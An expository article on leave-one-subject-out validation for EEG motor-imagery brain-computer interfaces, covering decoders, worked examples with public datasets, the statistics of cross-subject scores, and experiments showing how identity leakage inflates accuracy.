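# Leave-one-subject-out validation in brain-computer interfaces as a model for testing AI systems on unseen users

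## Motor-imagery interfaces and the leave-one-subject-out procedure

Leave-one-subject-out validation (LOSO) tests a model on people whose data was not used to train it. Given recordings from nine people, a researcher trains the model on eight, scores it on the ninth, repeats this until each person has been the test subject once, and averages the nine scores. The procedure is common in research on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), systems that turn brain signals into computer commands. These signals differ so much between people that a good score on people in the training data does not reliably predict how well the system will work for anyone else.

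Developers of other AI systems face the same difficulty whenever they train on some people's data and offer the product to others. A system can fail because people differ from one another, even within one population using the same equipment, or because the population or equipment changes between testing and use. Holding out one person at a time directly tests how well a system handles differences between people, but it is much less clear how well it tests for a change of population.

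### Imagined movement in the EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses a cap of electrodes to measure the small voltages that large numbers of nerve cells produce on the scalp. It requires no surgery, but its spatial resolution is low because currents spread through the brain, skull and skin before reaching the electrodes. *Optimizing Spatial Filters for Robust EEG Single-Trial Analysis* (Blankertz, Tomioka and colleagues, 2008) cites a simulation in which only half of the signal at each electrode came from sources within three centimetres.

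Idle parts of the brain produce steady rhythms. The areas that control movement and register touch produce one at about 8 to 14 cycles per second (hertz, Hz), called the mu rhythm, with a further component near 20 Hz. The mu rhythm weakens when a person moves or only imagines moving. Because each half of the brain controls the opposite hand, imagining a left-hand movement weakens the rhythm over the right motor cortex, and imagining a right-hand movement weakens it over the left. A motor-imagery BCI uses that difference to infer which movement the person is imagining. Paralysed patients show the same weakening when they intend to move, and restoring lost functions in such patients is the aim of BCIs for intentional control, according to *Review of the BCI Competition IV* (Tangermann, Müller and colleagues, 2012).

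The mu rhythm is faint, and in many people it overlaps with a much stronger rhythm that the visual cortex produces at 8 to 12 Hz. According to Blankertz and colleagues, some people show no mu rhythm on the scalp, which limits how well any decoder that relies on it can work for them.

### The classical decoder

A decoder takes one trial, a few seconds of EEG after a cue, and predicts which movement the person imagined. The classical decoder has three stages.

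A band-pass filter keeps only the frequencies where the motor rhythms lie, often 7 to 30 Hz, and removes slow drifts and faster noise.

Common spatial patterns (CSP) then combines the electrodes. A spatial filter is a list of weights, one per electrode, and the weighted sum of the electrodes acts as a new, virtual channel. CSP looks for weights that give the virtual channel a large variance in one class of trials and a small variance in the other. After band-pass filtering, variance is the same thing as the power of the rhythm, so the method finds the combinations of electrodes where the rhythm is strong during, say, right-hand imagery and weak during left-hand imagery. In mathematical terms, the researcher estimates a covariance matrix for each class, Σ₁ and Σ₂, which records how the electrodes fluctuate together, and solves

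Σ₁w = λΣ₂w

for the weight vectors w. With the usual scaling, the variances of a virtual channel in the two classes add up to one. A channel with 0.9 in one class and 0.1 in the other separates them well, and a channel with 0.5 in each is useless. Blankertz and colleagues often found it enough to keep six filters, the three most extreme in each direction.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard linear classifier, turns the six powers into a decision:

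f = β₀ + β₁ log P₁ + … + β₆ log P₆

Here P₁ to P₆ are the powers of the six virtual channels in the trial, and the β values are weights fitted to labelled examples. A positive f means one hand and a negative f the other. The constant β₀ sets the threshold between them.

Nearly everything in this chain depends on the person. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists brain anatomy, skull thickness, baseline rhythms and the mental strategy a person adopts as sources of difference. CSP weights that isolate one person's hand area may miss another's, and a threshold that suits one person may put nearly all of another's trials on the same side of it.

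### Calibration and three kinds of test

The usual remedy is to calibrate the decoder for each new user. The user first performs a long series of cued imagined movements, and the researcher fits the decoder to those. In the Berlin experiments that Blankertz and colleagues describe, this took 420 trials at one every 5.5 seconds, or about 38 minutes. Krauledat, Tangermann and colleagues (2008), in *Towards Zero Training for Brain-Computer Interfacing*, note that signals vary considerably between sessions of the same user, so researchers commonly recorded a new calibration at the start of each session. They proposed reusing filters from a person's earlier sessions, which helps long-term users but not newcomers. A decoder built from other people's recordings would let newcomers skip calibration too.

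Whether such a decoder works is a different question from whether a calibrated one does, and it needs a different split of the data:

- **Within-session testing** trains and tests on trials from one recording of one person. It shows how well a method can separate the classes under favourable conditions. Jayaram and Barachant (2018), in *MOABB*, a comparison of decoding methods across 12 public data sets, chose it as the best case for any method, since the signal has little time to drift.
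- **Cross-session testing** trains on one day and tests the same person on another. It shows whether an old calibration still serves.
- **Cross-subject testing** trains on some people and tests on others. It shows whether a newcomer can do without calibration.

LOSO is the most common form of cross-subject testing for small data sets. Researchers with more subjects often hold out several at a time or keep one fixed group for testing.

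### The procedure step by step

Suppose a data set holds recordings from N people. For each person k in turn:

1. Set aside everything recorded from person k, on every day.
2. Make all design choices, such as the frequency band, the number of CSP filters or the moment to stop training a neural network, with data from the other N − 1 people only. This usually means holding out some of those people in an inner round of tests, an arrangement called nested cross-validation.
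3. Fit every part of the decoder to the same N − 1 people.
4. Freeze the decoder, run it on person k's trials, and note the share of correct guesses, aₖ.
5. Discard the decoder and start afresh with the next person.

The LOSO score is the mean of the N held-out subjects' scores, (a₁ + … + a_N)/N. It measures the training method rather than any single decoder, because the procedure trains a different decoder for each held-out subject.

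Mistakes occur at the second and third steps. CSP uses the class labels, so Blankertz and colleagues insist that researchers recompute the filters in every round. Computing them once on the full data set brings the test person's labels into training and makes the error look far too low. *TFOC-Net* (2025), which presents a neural network for motor imagery, remarks that other studies sometimes make the cruder mistake of putting part of the test person's data into the training set.

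Splitting by person also guards against a shortcut that is a bigger problem in other uses of EEG. In a test for Alzheimer's disease, each person has the same label throughout. If a researcher cuts everyone's recordings into segments and shuffles them, the same people land in both the training and test data, and a network can score well by identifying the person instead of detecting the disease. Li and colleagues point out that motor imagery does not offer this shortcut, because each person performs every class and identity does not reveal the label. A shuffled split still overstates how well a motor-imagery decoder would work on a new person, because the decoder has been partly fitted to the test person, as it would be in calibration.

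### A worked example with nine people

The standard small data set for this work is number 2a of BCI Competition IV, a public contest for decoding methods. The software library MOABB lists it as BNCI2014_001. A laboratory in Graz, Austria, recorded nine people with 22 electrodes, sampling 250 times a second, while they imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, both feet or the tongue. Each person completed two sessions on different days. Each session had six runs of 48 trials (12 per movement), for a total of 288 trials per session and 576 per person.

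Each trial began with a cross on the screen and a short tone. Two seconds later, an arrow showed which movement to imagine, and the person imagined it until the cross disappeared six seconds into the trial. Participants received no feedback, so the recordings don't include any attempts to adjust to a decoder.

In the first round of LOSO, the researcher sets aside all 576 trials from person 1. The other eight people supply 4,608 training trials, 1,152 for each movement. Since CSP in its basic form separates two classes, the researcher can fit one set of filters for each movement against the other three, then train a classifier on the power of the filtered signals. The researcher then tests the decoder on person 1's 576 trials, where random guessing would get about a quarter right. The researcher repeats this for each of the other eight people, so each of the 5,184 trials is used for testing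 once.

The competition posed a cross-session problem. Entrants had labelled data from one day for each person and had to decode the other day. Tangermann and colleagues report that the winner reached a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With four equally frequent classes, that corresponds to roughly 68% correct. Researchers now use these recordings to test decoding both across sessions and across subjects. *A Band-Aware Riemannian Network with Domain Adaptation* (2026), for instance, trains on the first session and tests on the second to measure performance across sessions, and uses LOSO to measure it across subjects.

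In *Nimbus Studio reproduces reference BCI decoding pipelines*, Musienko (2026) ran CSP with LDA on both tests. It scored 61.2% when trained on one day and tested on the other within the same person, but 39.2% under LOSO. Musienko works for the company that makes the software being tested, but separate scripts using standard libraries gave the same two figures. The LOSO decoders did far worse even though they had sixteen times as many training trials (4,608 from other people, against 288 from the same person on another day).

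The ranking of methods can also change when the test person's data is left out of training. The winning entry in the competition used filter-bank CSP, which splits the signal into narrow frequency bands and computes CSP filters in each. Lotte, Guan and Ang (2009), in *Comparison of Designs Towards a Subject-Independent Brain-Computer Interface based on Motor Imagery*, tested it on the left-hand and right-hand trials of the same nine people, where chance is 50%. With LDA and each person's own data, it was the best of five methods, at 81.1%, but with data from the other eight people it was the worst, at 62.2%. Plain CSP fell less, from 74.8% to 65.1%, but that was barely above the 64.2% scored by an untrained rule that compared the power over the two motor cortices.

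Lotte and colleagues suspected that narrow bands fit one person's frequencies too closely, and mixing wide and narrow bands raised the cross-subject score to 71.0%. That figure is probably a little too high, because it is the best result from more than thirty combinations of features and classifiers, all tested on the same nine people, whose scores had also prompted the change of bands. No decoder was trained on the person it was tested on, but the choice among decoders depended on the scores of all nine people.

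An average over nine people also hides the differences between them. *Meta-cognitive Multi-scale Hierarchical Reasoning for Motor Imagery Decoding* (2025) reports a four-class LOSO mean of 52.7% for EEGNet, a small neural network widely used on EEG, but only 40.7% for person 2 and 43.5% for person 5.

### Eighty-three people: the study by Fazli and colleagues

Nine people is a small sample to learn from. In 2009, Fazli, Grozea and colleagues used 83 in *Subject independent EEG-based BCI decoding*, drawing on recordings their group had accumulated over the years. They wanted to eliminate the half hour of calibration, which would be the main delay if new dry electrodes removed the half hour it took to fit a cap. Each person contributed one session of 150 trials of imagined left-hand or right-hand movement, with 45 electrodes common to all the recordings.

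The method builds a large committee of decoders and lets it vote. The researchers passed each person's recording through 18 different band-pass filters, 12 of them within the mu range, and fitted CSP and LDA to each filtered version. That gave 83 × 18 = 1,494 small decoders, each tied to one person and one frequency band. To decode a test person, they removed that person's 18 decoders and combined the outputs of the remaining 1,476:

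h(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ(x) − b

Here cᵢⱼ(x) is the output on trial x of the decoder for frequency band i and person j, wᵢⱼ is that decoder's weight in the vote, and b is the threshold. The researchers chose the weights by regression on the other 82 people's trials, with a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so only a small fraction of the decoders contribute to the vote. A setting called α controls the penalty's strength. The researchers also tried other ways of combining the outputs, including a support vector machine (another standard classifier) and a plain average.

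For comparison, they trained an ordinary CSP decoder for each person on seven eighths of the trials in the session and tested it on the rest. They also scored two simple rules that compare the left and right sides of the head. The table gives the percentage of trials each method got wrong across the 83 people.

| Method | Best quarter of people at or below | Median | Three quarters of people at or below | People with error under 25% |
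| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSP fitted to the person | 11.9 | 25.9 | 41.4 | 39 |
| Committee, support vector machine | 18.7 | 28.7 | 41.3 | 29 |
| Committee, sparse regression | 16.0 | 29.3 | 40.7 | 36 |
| Committee, plain average | 17.3 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 31 |
| Left-right comparison, Laplace-filtered | 22.0 | 34.7 | 45.3 | 24 |
| Left-right comparison, unfiltered | 31.3 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 11 |

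The median loss from skipping calibration was about three percentage points, measured against a within-session test that favours the calibrated decoder. The loss was mostly among people whose signals are easy to decode. For people with poor signals, the calibrated decoder did no better than the committee, and neither was much use. The plain average performed surprisingly close to the sparse regression, so most of the gain over the simple rules seems to come from having many people in the committee rather than from how their decoders are weighted. The regression selected some decoders from people with weak signals and left out some from people with excellent signals.

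*Subject-independent mental state classification in single trials* (Fazli, Popescu and colleagues, 2009), a companion paper using data from 45 people, reached a similar conclusion. Both studies were offline analyses of existing recordings.

Fazli and colleagues write that they took great care to exclude the test person's data. They did exclude it when fitting the weights, but two other parts of the decoder are less strictly separated from it.

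One is the threshold b. A new person's outputs may all be shifted to one side, so that the decoder answers "left" almost every time even though the outputs for left and right trials are well separated. To correct this, the researchers subtracted the average output over all trials in the test person's session, assuming that left and right were equally frequent. This used no labels, so the person still needed no labelled calibration, but strictly speaking the person was no longer unseen. The guess about the first trial depended on signals from the last, which a live system would not yet have. For this reason, the rules of BCI Competition IV barred entrants from using the full unlabelled test set in advance. Li and colleagues call a method domain adaptation if it uses unlabelled data from the target person, and domain generalisation only if it uses none.

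A live system could estimate the correction during use, and Fazli and colleagues cite several ways of doing so. The reported errors are therefore a fair guide to performance for a newcomer who has already used the system for a while and chooses left and right about equally often. They are a weaker guide to performance in the first minute of use, or for someone who mostly chooses left. The paper gives no scores without the correction, so it is unknown how much of the result depends on it.

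The other is the penalty setting α. The researchers tuned it on a small random subset of the 83 people, predicting those people's labels from other people's data, and used the same value for everyone. The people in the subset were later scored like the rest, although their own labels had influenced the decoder. This is leakage, if only through a single number. The remaining people's labels were not used directly in the tuning, but their recordings may have been in the training data at that stage. A nested design would have tuned α again in each round, using only the other 82 people. The effect is probably small, because the plain average has no α to tune and its median error is only 1.4 points higher.

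A similar choice may matter more for the support vector machine. The researchers ran each method with 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the training data, and the comparison with calibrated decoders uses the best of the four results. For the sparse regression, the best result came from the run with the most data, which a cautious researcher would have picked anyway. For the support vector machine, it came from the run with 20% of the data, which gave 28.7%, while the other three runs gave between 31.3 and 33.1%. Someone who had to fix the amount of data before seeing the test scores would have had no obvious reason to choose 20%, so 29.3% is the safer figure to take from the study.

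## Theory: what a score on held-out people estimates

The 83-person study describes people a laboratory had already recorded. To apply its results to future users, a developer has to make an assumption about the populations the two groups come from.

### Two levels of sampling

The usual assumption has two levels. The laboratory draws people at random from a population, then draws trials at random from each person. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, write this as

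P₁, …, P_N ~ Π

where Π is the population and each Pⱼ is a probability distribution that describes one person's trials. Two trials from the same person come from the same Pⱼ, so they resemble each other more than trials from two different people do. Dunn and colleagues distinguish predicting an observation on a new subject, which takes a fresh draw from Π, from predicting another observation on a subject already in the data. A zero-calibration decoder has to do the former, and a calibrated decoder only the latter.

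For a fixed decoder f, let acc(f, P) be the share of trials it would get right over an unlimited recording of a person with distribution P. The target is the average of acc(f, P) over new people drawn from Π. For a training procedure, the average also runs over the people who happened to supply the training data:

A(n) = expected accuracy on a new person, after training on n people drawn at random

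LOSO trains each fold's decoder on N − 1 people, so each fold score and the mean of the scores have the expected value A(N − 1). LOSO therefore estimates how well the procedure works when trained on one person fewer than the data set contains.

Leaving one person out of training hardly matters with 83 people, but it might with nine. Decoders usually improve with more training people, so the score will tend to be slightly too low. This bias grows when the researcher sets aside more people to choose settings. In *ThinkNet*, Basit, Rehman and Shafique (2026) searched for compact networks on the nine-person competition data described earlier. In each fold of the search they kept one person for testing and another for validation, so those scores estimate A(7).

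### The decoder that nobody tested

After LOSO, a developer usually trains a final decoder on all N people and ships it, even though no fold tested that decoder. Its accuracy depends on which N people the laboratory recruited, and the LOSO score may contain little information about the effect of that sample.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved an extreme version of this in *Cross-validation* for ordinary linear regression with Gaussian noise. Once the input features are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. To judge that model, a researcher could just as well run cross-validation on a second data set with the same inputs and freshly drawn outcomes. Cross-validation instead tracks the average error over many training sets that might have been drawn from the same population. EEG decoders are not linear regressions, so the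 theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but Bates and colleagues cite earlier work that also found only a weak link between the cross-validation estimate and the fitted model's true error.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish between evaluating a model, which matters to someone about to deploy it, and evaluating an algorithm, which matters to someone proposing a new method. Evaluating the model is easy with fresh test data. For the algorithm, they prove that any test that can only run it and look at the results has very limited power, unless the data set is many times larger than the training set of interest. LOSO doesn't meet this condition, since it uses N people to judge training on N − 1. It still gives a sensible estimate of A(N − 1), but a confidence statement about A(N − 1) requires further assumptions.

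### How precise the average is

Suppose first that one fixed decoder meets N fresh people with m trials each. Let σ_b² be the variance of true accuracy between people, and σ_w² the average variance of a single trial's outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) around that person's own accuracy. Then

Var(mean score) = σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N·m)

More trials shrink only the within-person part. The between-person part shrinks only with more people.

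One of the compact networks in *ThinkNet* scored 44.35% under LOSO on the four-class task, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points across nine people. (The score may be slightly too high, because data from eight of the nine people had guided the choice of that network.) Using 15 points for simplicity, the standard error of the mean is 15/√9 = 5 points. A 95% interval based on the t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom extends 2.31 standard errors each way, or about ±11.5 points. Even with 288 trials per person, the population average could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 56%.

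Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the choice of people. At 44% accuracy, chance variation over 288 trials gives one person's score a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Unlimited trials from the same nine people would remove only that noise, lowering the spread across people from 15 to 14.7 points and the standard error from 5.0 to 4.9. Recording nine more people would lower the standard error to 3.5 and narrow the interval to ±7.5. An interval of ±5 would take about 38 people in total.

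The same fact can be put in terms of correlation. The within-person correlation,

r = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²)

is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials from the same person. Writing σ² for σ_b² + σ_w², the variance becomes

Var(mean score) = σ²/(N·m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The part before the bracket is the variance the researcher would get if every trial came from a different person. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases that variance. Although r is only about 0.09 in the example, each person contributes 288 trials, so the design effect is 1 + 287 × 0.09, or roughly 26. The 2,592 trials therefore estimate the population average about as precisely as one trial from each of 100 different people would. A researcher who treated the trials as independent would report ±1.9 points instead of ±11.5.

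This may also be why one person's data is a poor guide to the next person's. In a wider search, Basit and colleagues compared ten families of decoder and, in each fold, picked the family that did best on a single validation person. The chosen families averaged 40.01% on the test people. Picking a family at random would have given 38.29%, and always using EEGNet gave 40.29%. The families' ranking on the validation person correlated only weakly (0.256) with their ranking on the test person.

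### Why the folds are not independent

LOSO trains a different decoder for each test person. With nine people, any two decoders share seven of their eight training people, and each person is used once for testing and eight times for training. One very odd recording can therefore shift eight of the nine scores in the same direction.

Let v be the variance of a single fold's score and c the covariance between the scores of two folds. Then

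Var(LOSO mean) = v/N + c·(N − 1)/N

The usual method estimates the variance of the mean score by dividing the sample variance of the N scores by N. On average this gives (v − c)/N, which is less than the true variance by exactly c. The researcher can't estimate c from the scores, because anything that shifts all the folds together leaves their sample variance unchanged, and the researcher sees only one mean.

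Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased under all distributions. Their proof covers leave-one-out designs, which include LOSO if each person's whole recording counts as a single example. In their regression simulations, the covariance between folds contributed a great deal to the variance in small samples. This contribution shrank as the sample grew, unless the data contained outliers, in which case the covariance stayed as important as the ordinary variance.

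The covariance is usually positive, which makes the standard intervals too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 observations, 1,000 features and ten folds. Intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. That factor is specific to the simulation and can't be applied directly to an EEG result. Still, nine people is a small sample, and the ±11.5 points above is more likely to be too narrow than too wide. Basit and colleagues call their intervals descriptive for this reason.

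### Leaving out several people at a time

*The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues, 2025) describes LOSO as a special case of leave-N-subjects-out, which holds out a group of people in each fold. With 100 people in ten groups, leave-N-subjects-out takes ten rounds of training instead of the hundred LOSO needs, and each person is still tested exactly once.

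Leaving out a group instead of one person makes the training set smaller. Bengio and Grandvalet note that cross-validation that leaves out m of n examples estimates performance after training on n − m. Leaving out ten of the 100 people at a time means training on 90 instead of 99, a minor loss. Splitting nine people into three groups leaves six for training instead of eight, which could matter a good deal.

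It is harder to predict how holding out larger groups affects precision. The number of test people stays the same, so the between-person part of the variance doesn't change, but the training sets overlap less. In a simulation with 120 examples, Bengio and Grandvalet found that the variance changed smoothly with the number of folds, and their analysis gives no general reason to prefer very few folds or very many. Larger groups do make low scores easier to interpret. In LOSO, each person is tested with a different decoder, so a low score could come from the person or the decoder. When ten people are tested with the same decoder, differences among their scores come from the people and their trials.

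A developer with plenty of data can keep one group of people out of all development until a final test. This tests the decoder that users will receive, provided the developer ships it without retraining. However, the developer can't train on those people's data, a loss that few laboratories with nine subjects would accept.

### The average and the next person

A new user cares less about the population average than about their own score. If people's scores follow a normal curve, a 95% interval for the next person's score is the mean plus or minus

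2.31 × 15 × √(1 + 1/9) ≈ 36 points

which in the *ThinkNet* example runs from about 8% to 81%. (The lower end is unrealistic when guessing gives 25%, so the normal curve is clearly a rough description here.) With unlimited test people the interval for the average would shrink to nothing, but the interval for the next person would still be about ±29 points.

Scores can vary widely from one held-out person to another. Ergezer (2026), in *Temporal Context and Architecture*, trained networks on EEG from 40 people to tell which of three films a person was watching, or whether the person was resting. On 32-second segments, the better of the two networks tested under LOSO averaged 55.9%, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points. Its scores in individual folds ranged from 21% to 100%. Guessing among four equally common classes would give 25%, so the lowest score was below chance.

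LOSO on 40 people should have 40 folds, but Ergezer ran 60, citing "multiple sessions per subject". Each fold therefore seems to be a session rather than a person. Ergezer does not state whether a held-out person's other sessions were excluded from the training data. If they weren't, some folds tested the network on people it had already learned from, and 55.9% overestimates its performance on new people. The bias could be substantial, since the same network reached 94.4% when Ergezer deliberately included the same people in training and testing.

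Even if the sessions were properly separated, the 60 sessions came from only 40 people. Treating the folds as independent gives a standard error of 2.1 points, while counting 40 people gives about 2.5. Neither figure accounts for the training data that the folds share. The extreme scores also need some caution, because the paper doesn't report how many segments each fold contained, and a perfect score on a short session could be partly luck.

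### What exchangeability buys

Some statements about the next person rely on exchangeability rather than a normal distribution. Exchangeability means that the joint probability of the data is the same whatever the order of the people, so nothing systematic sets the next person apart from those already tested. Random sampling from one population guarantees this, but testing on students and then selling to stroke patients does not. A later section covers such changes of population.

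Suppose a developer tests one fixed decoder on S new people. If the next person is exchangeable with them, that person's score is equally likely to take any rank among the S + 1 scores. The probability that it is the lowest is 1/(S + 1), or slightly less if ties are possible. The chance that the next person scores below everyone tested so far is therefore 10% after nine people, 5% after 19 and 1% after 99.

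This probability averages over the people tested as well as the next person. A laboratory that happened to recruit nine unusually good subjects faces a higher risk than 10%, and can't tell from its data that it does. A claim about the population itself therefore takes more people. Suppose the developer sets a floor in advance, say 60% correct in one session, and wants to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the population would fall below it. If 5% or more would, then the chance that S people drawn independently all clear the floor is at most 0.95^S. This drops below 5% at S = 59:

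0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051, 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

Supporting the claim therefore requires testing 59 people with no failures, or 93 people if one of them fails. Showing that the share is below 1% requires 299 people with no failures. Nine people with no failures support only the claim that fewer than about 28% of the population would fall below the floor.

### How refitting weakens the guarantee

All of these numbers are calculated as if every person were tested on the same decoder. A LOSO study with 59 people and no failures has instead tested 59 different decoders, each on one person, and the developer then ships a 60th that the study did not test.

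Statisticians have studied this problem for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true answer with a chosen probability 1 − α. The jackknife applies the LOSO procedure to single data points. It measures the error on each point with a model trained on the others, retrains on all the data, and uses the collected errors as the margin around the final model's prediction. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, showed that in the worst case such an interval never contains the answer. Their counterexample uses a contrived algorithm that always gets worse when it receives one more data point. No guarantee can hold for every algorithm because, as *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains, the final model is trained on one more observation than the models whose errors set the margin, so those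 errors are not quite comparable to its own.

Barber and colleagues repaired the method by building the interval from the leave-one-out models' predictions. The coverage guarantee then holds for any data distribution, but at 1 − 2α instead of 1 − α, so a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed only 80% coverage. They also showed that the factor of two cannot be removed in general. In practice, both methods usually have close to the nominal coverage, and they provably do when the algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one data point barely changes its predictions.

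Each LOSO fold leaves one person out of the training data, which can change the decoder. With 59 people the change is probably small, and if someone checks that it is, the fold scores can reasonably be treated as if they came from the final decoder. That assumption is much harder to defend with nine people, because each supplies a ninth of the data.

### Prediction sets for grouped data

Conformal prediction avoids refitting by splitting the data once. The decoder returns a set of possible answers, such as "left hand or feet", that contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α. The researcher trains the decoder on part of the data, then uses the remaining trials to measure how badly the correct answer fits the decoder's output. The threshold is the misfit that a share 1 − α of those trials do not exceed, with a small correction for sample size. For a new trial, the set includes every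 movement whose misfit is at or below the threshold.

The standard version requires the new trial to be exchangeable with the trials that set the threshold, but a new person's trial is not, because the existing trials are clustered by person. Dunn and colleagues proposed picking one trial at random from each person and discarding the rest. The remaining trials are exchangeable with a new person's trial, but the threshold becomes unstable because it depends on so little data. Repeating the draw many times and averaging stabilizes it, though they could prove only the weaker 1 − 2α guarantee for that method.

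Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, found a way to use every trial. If K people set the threshold, each person gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among that person's trials. The remaining 1/(K + 1) stands for the new person, whose unknown misfit the method treats as infinite. This restores the full 1 − α guarantee for a trial from a new person. Lee and colleagues also proved that Dunn and colleagues' repeated draws reach 1 − α, provided the number of trials per person is exchangeable too.

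Because of the infinite term, the threshold is again finite only if enough people are used to set it. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19, in addition to the people whose data trained the decoder, because the new person's weight must be no more than 5%. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the set always contains all four movements, however many trials each person contributed.

Even the full guarantee is an average over people. A method with 90% coverage could be right on every trial for nine people in ten and wrong on every trial for the tenth. In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) therefore aim for a stronger property, that with probability at least 1 − δ, the sets cover at least a share 1 − α of the new group's cases. For each held-out group, they find the margin that would have covered 1 − α of its cases, then take a high quantile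 of those margins.

One version of their method retrains with each group left out, as LOSO does, and keeps the full guarantee. But its intervals are wider, stretching from the lowest to the highest prediction among the leave-one-out models, with a margin added. In tests on chemical sensors and species classification, this version tended to give smaller sets than a single split when there were few groups, while the single split did better when there were many. Both could be overcautious. Duchi and colleagues found that limited information from the new group made the sets smaller. For a brain-computer interface, getting that information would mean asking the new user for a short recording after all.

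## Experiments that score the same EEG recordings under different splits

The guarantees in the previous section all depend on the test person being new to the decoder. To measure how much a score changes when that condition fails, researchers have run the same experiment twice with the same recordings, network design and training settings, changing only the rule that assigns data to training and testing. Any difference between the two scores must come from the split, apart from random variation in the network's starting weights and in which people are assigned to which fold.

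Scoring the same recordings under two splits can show that the splits give different accuracies, but not which one is closer to the accuracy on new people. To find that out, researchers need data from a further group of people whom neither split included, or a simulation in which they know the true accuracy.

### Recognising the patient instead of the disease

A clinical EEG recording lasts several minutes, but a neural network needs thousands of training examples, so researchers cut each recording into segments of a few seconds and treat each segment as an example. If they shuffle the segments before splitting them into training and test sets, segments from the same person can end up in both, and the network can recognise the person instead of the disease, a problem called identity leakage.

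Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate the effect of the split with a single feature, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten records. Under a random split, the training data for a test record at 0.4 includes other records at that speed, all labelled healthy, so the classifier scores 100%. If the researcher holds out whole people, the classifier can learn at best that faster walkers tend to be healthy. It then misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, and scores about 50%.

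Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, found almost the same contrast in real recordings. They used 49 patients with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease and 49 people who complained of memory problems but did not meet the criteria for even mild impairment. Their network, whose design they copied from an earlier study, classified two-second segments of resting EEG. Its accuracy was 99.8% when the segments were shuffled before splitting, but 53.0% when whole people were held out. The 95% interval for the lower score, 43.1 to 64.8%, included the 50% expected from guessing. The 99.8% score therefore gave no evidence that the network could diagnose a new patient.

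Their other experiment trained a network to detect seizures in 1.5-second segments from 14 people with epilepsy. Accuracy fell from 79.1% when segments were shuffled to 65.1% when people were held out. Identifying the patient isn't enough to tell whether a segment contains a seizure, because every patient contributes segments with and without seizures. But the network may learn what one patient's seizures look like, and a random split can put pieces of the same seizure in both the training and test sets.

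Brookshire and colleagues also surveyed 63 studies that used deep learning on EEG to identify neurological or psychiatric conditions. Only 17, or 27%, clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split. Another 39 split by segment, three did both in different analyses, and four were unclear. The survey counted a study as splitting by segment if it cut recordings into segments and did not mention splitting by person. It also included in this group studies that deliberately trained a separate model for each patient, which is a legitimate aim if the model will only ever serve that patient. Some of the 39 may therefore be sound, but a reader can't tell which ones from their scores.

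### The same comparison with 100,000 networks

Del Pup and colleagues made the comparison on a far larger scale, training more than 100,000 networks across three tasks. The first was to distinguish 40 people with Parkinson's disease, off their medication, from 41 healthy people. The second was to distinguish between 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy people. The third was a four-class movement task in which 106 healthy people opened and closed their left or right fist, or imagined doing so.

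On each task they trained four networks, which they rank from simplest to most complex as ShallowConvNet, EEGNet, DeepConvNet and T-ResNet. They divided the data in five ways:

- **Random ten-fold** shuffles the windows (segments of about four seconds) into ten parts and ignores whom they came from.
- **Leave-N-subjects-out** divides the people into ten groups and holds out one group at a time.
- **LOSO** holds out one person at a time.
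- **Nested leave-N-subjects-out** holds out one group for the final test, then divides the remaining people into ten groups again, each of which takes a turn at deciding when training stops.
- **Nested LOSO** does the same with single people, one for the final test and one for stopping, in every possible pairing.

Each cell in the table gives the median F1 score under random ten-fold cross-validation, followed by the median under leave-N-subjects-out, which tests the network on people held out of training. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's windows that the network labels correctly with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

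| Network | Parkinson's | Alzheimer's | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShallowConvNet | 1.00 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.54 |
| EEGNet | 0.99 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.55 |
| DeepConvNet | 1.00 / 0.52 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 0.65 / 0.56 |
| T-ResNet | 0.85 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.47 |

Under the random split, three of the four networks look almost perfect on both disease tasks. Del Pup and colleagues mainly report balanced accuracy, the share of windows a network classifies correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. When the networks were tested on people held out of training, ShallowConvNet's median balanced accuracy was 85.4% for Parkinson's (guessing would give 50%), 58.1% for Alzheimer's (33%) and 54.7% for movement (25%). DeepConvNet did slightly better on Alzheimer's (58.8%) and movement (56.3%), but its Parkinson's median was 53.3%.

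DeepConvNet's 53.3% was partly bad luck. Del Pup and colleagues repeated the test with four other random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the grouping of people, and its median was between 62.0 and 74.2%. ShallowConvNet's stayed between 82.2 and 85.4% across all five seeds. Even with 81 people, a comparison of networks based on one run and one grouping can be off by twenty points.

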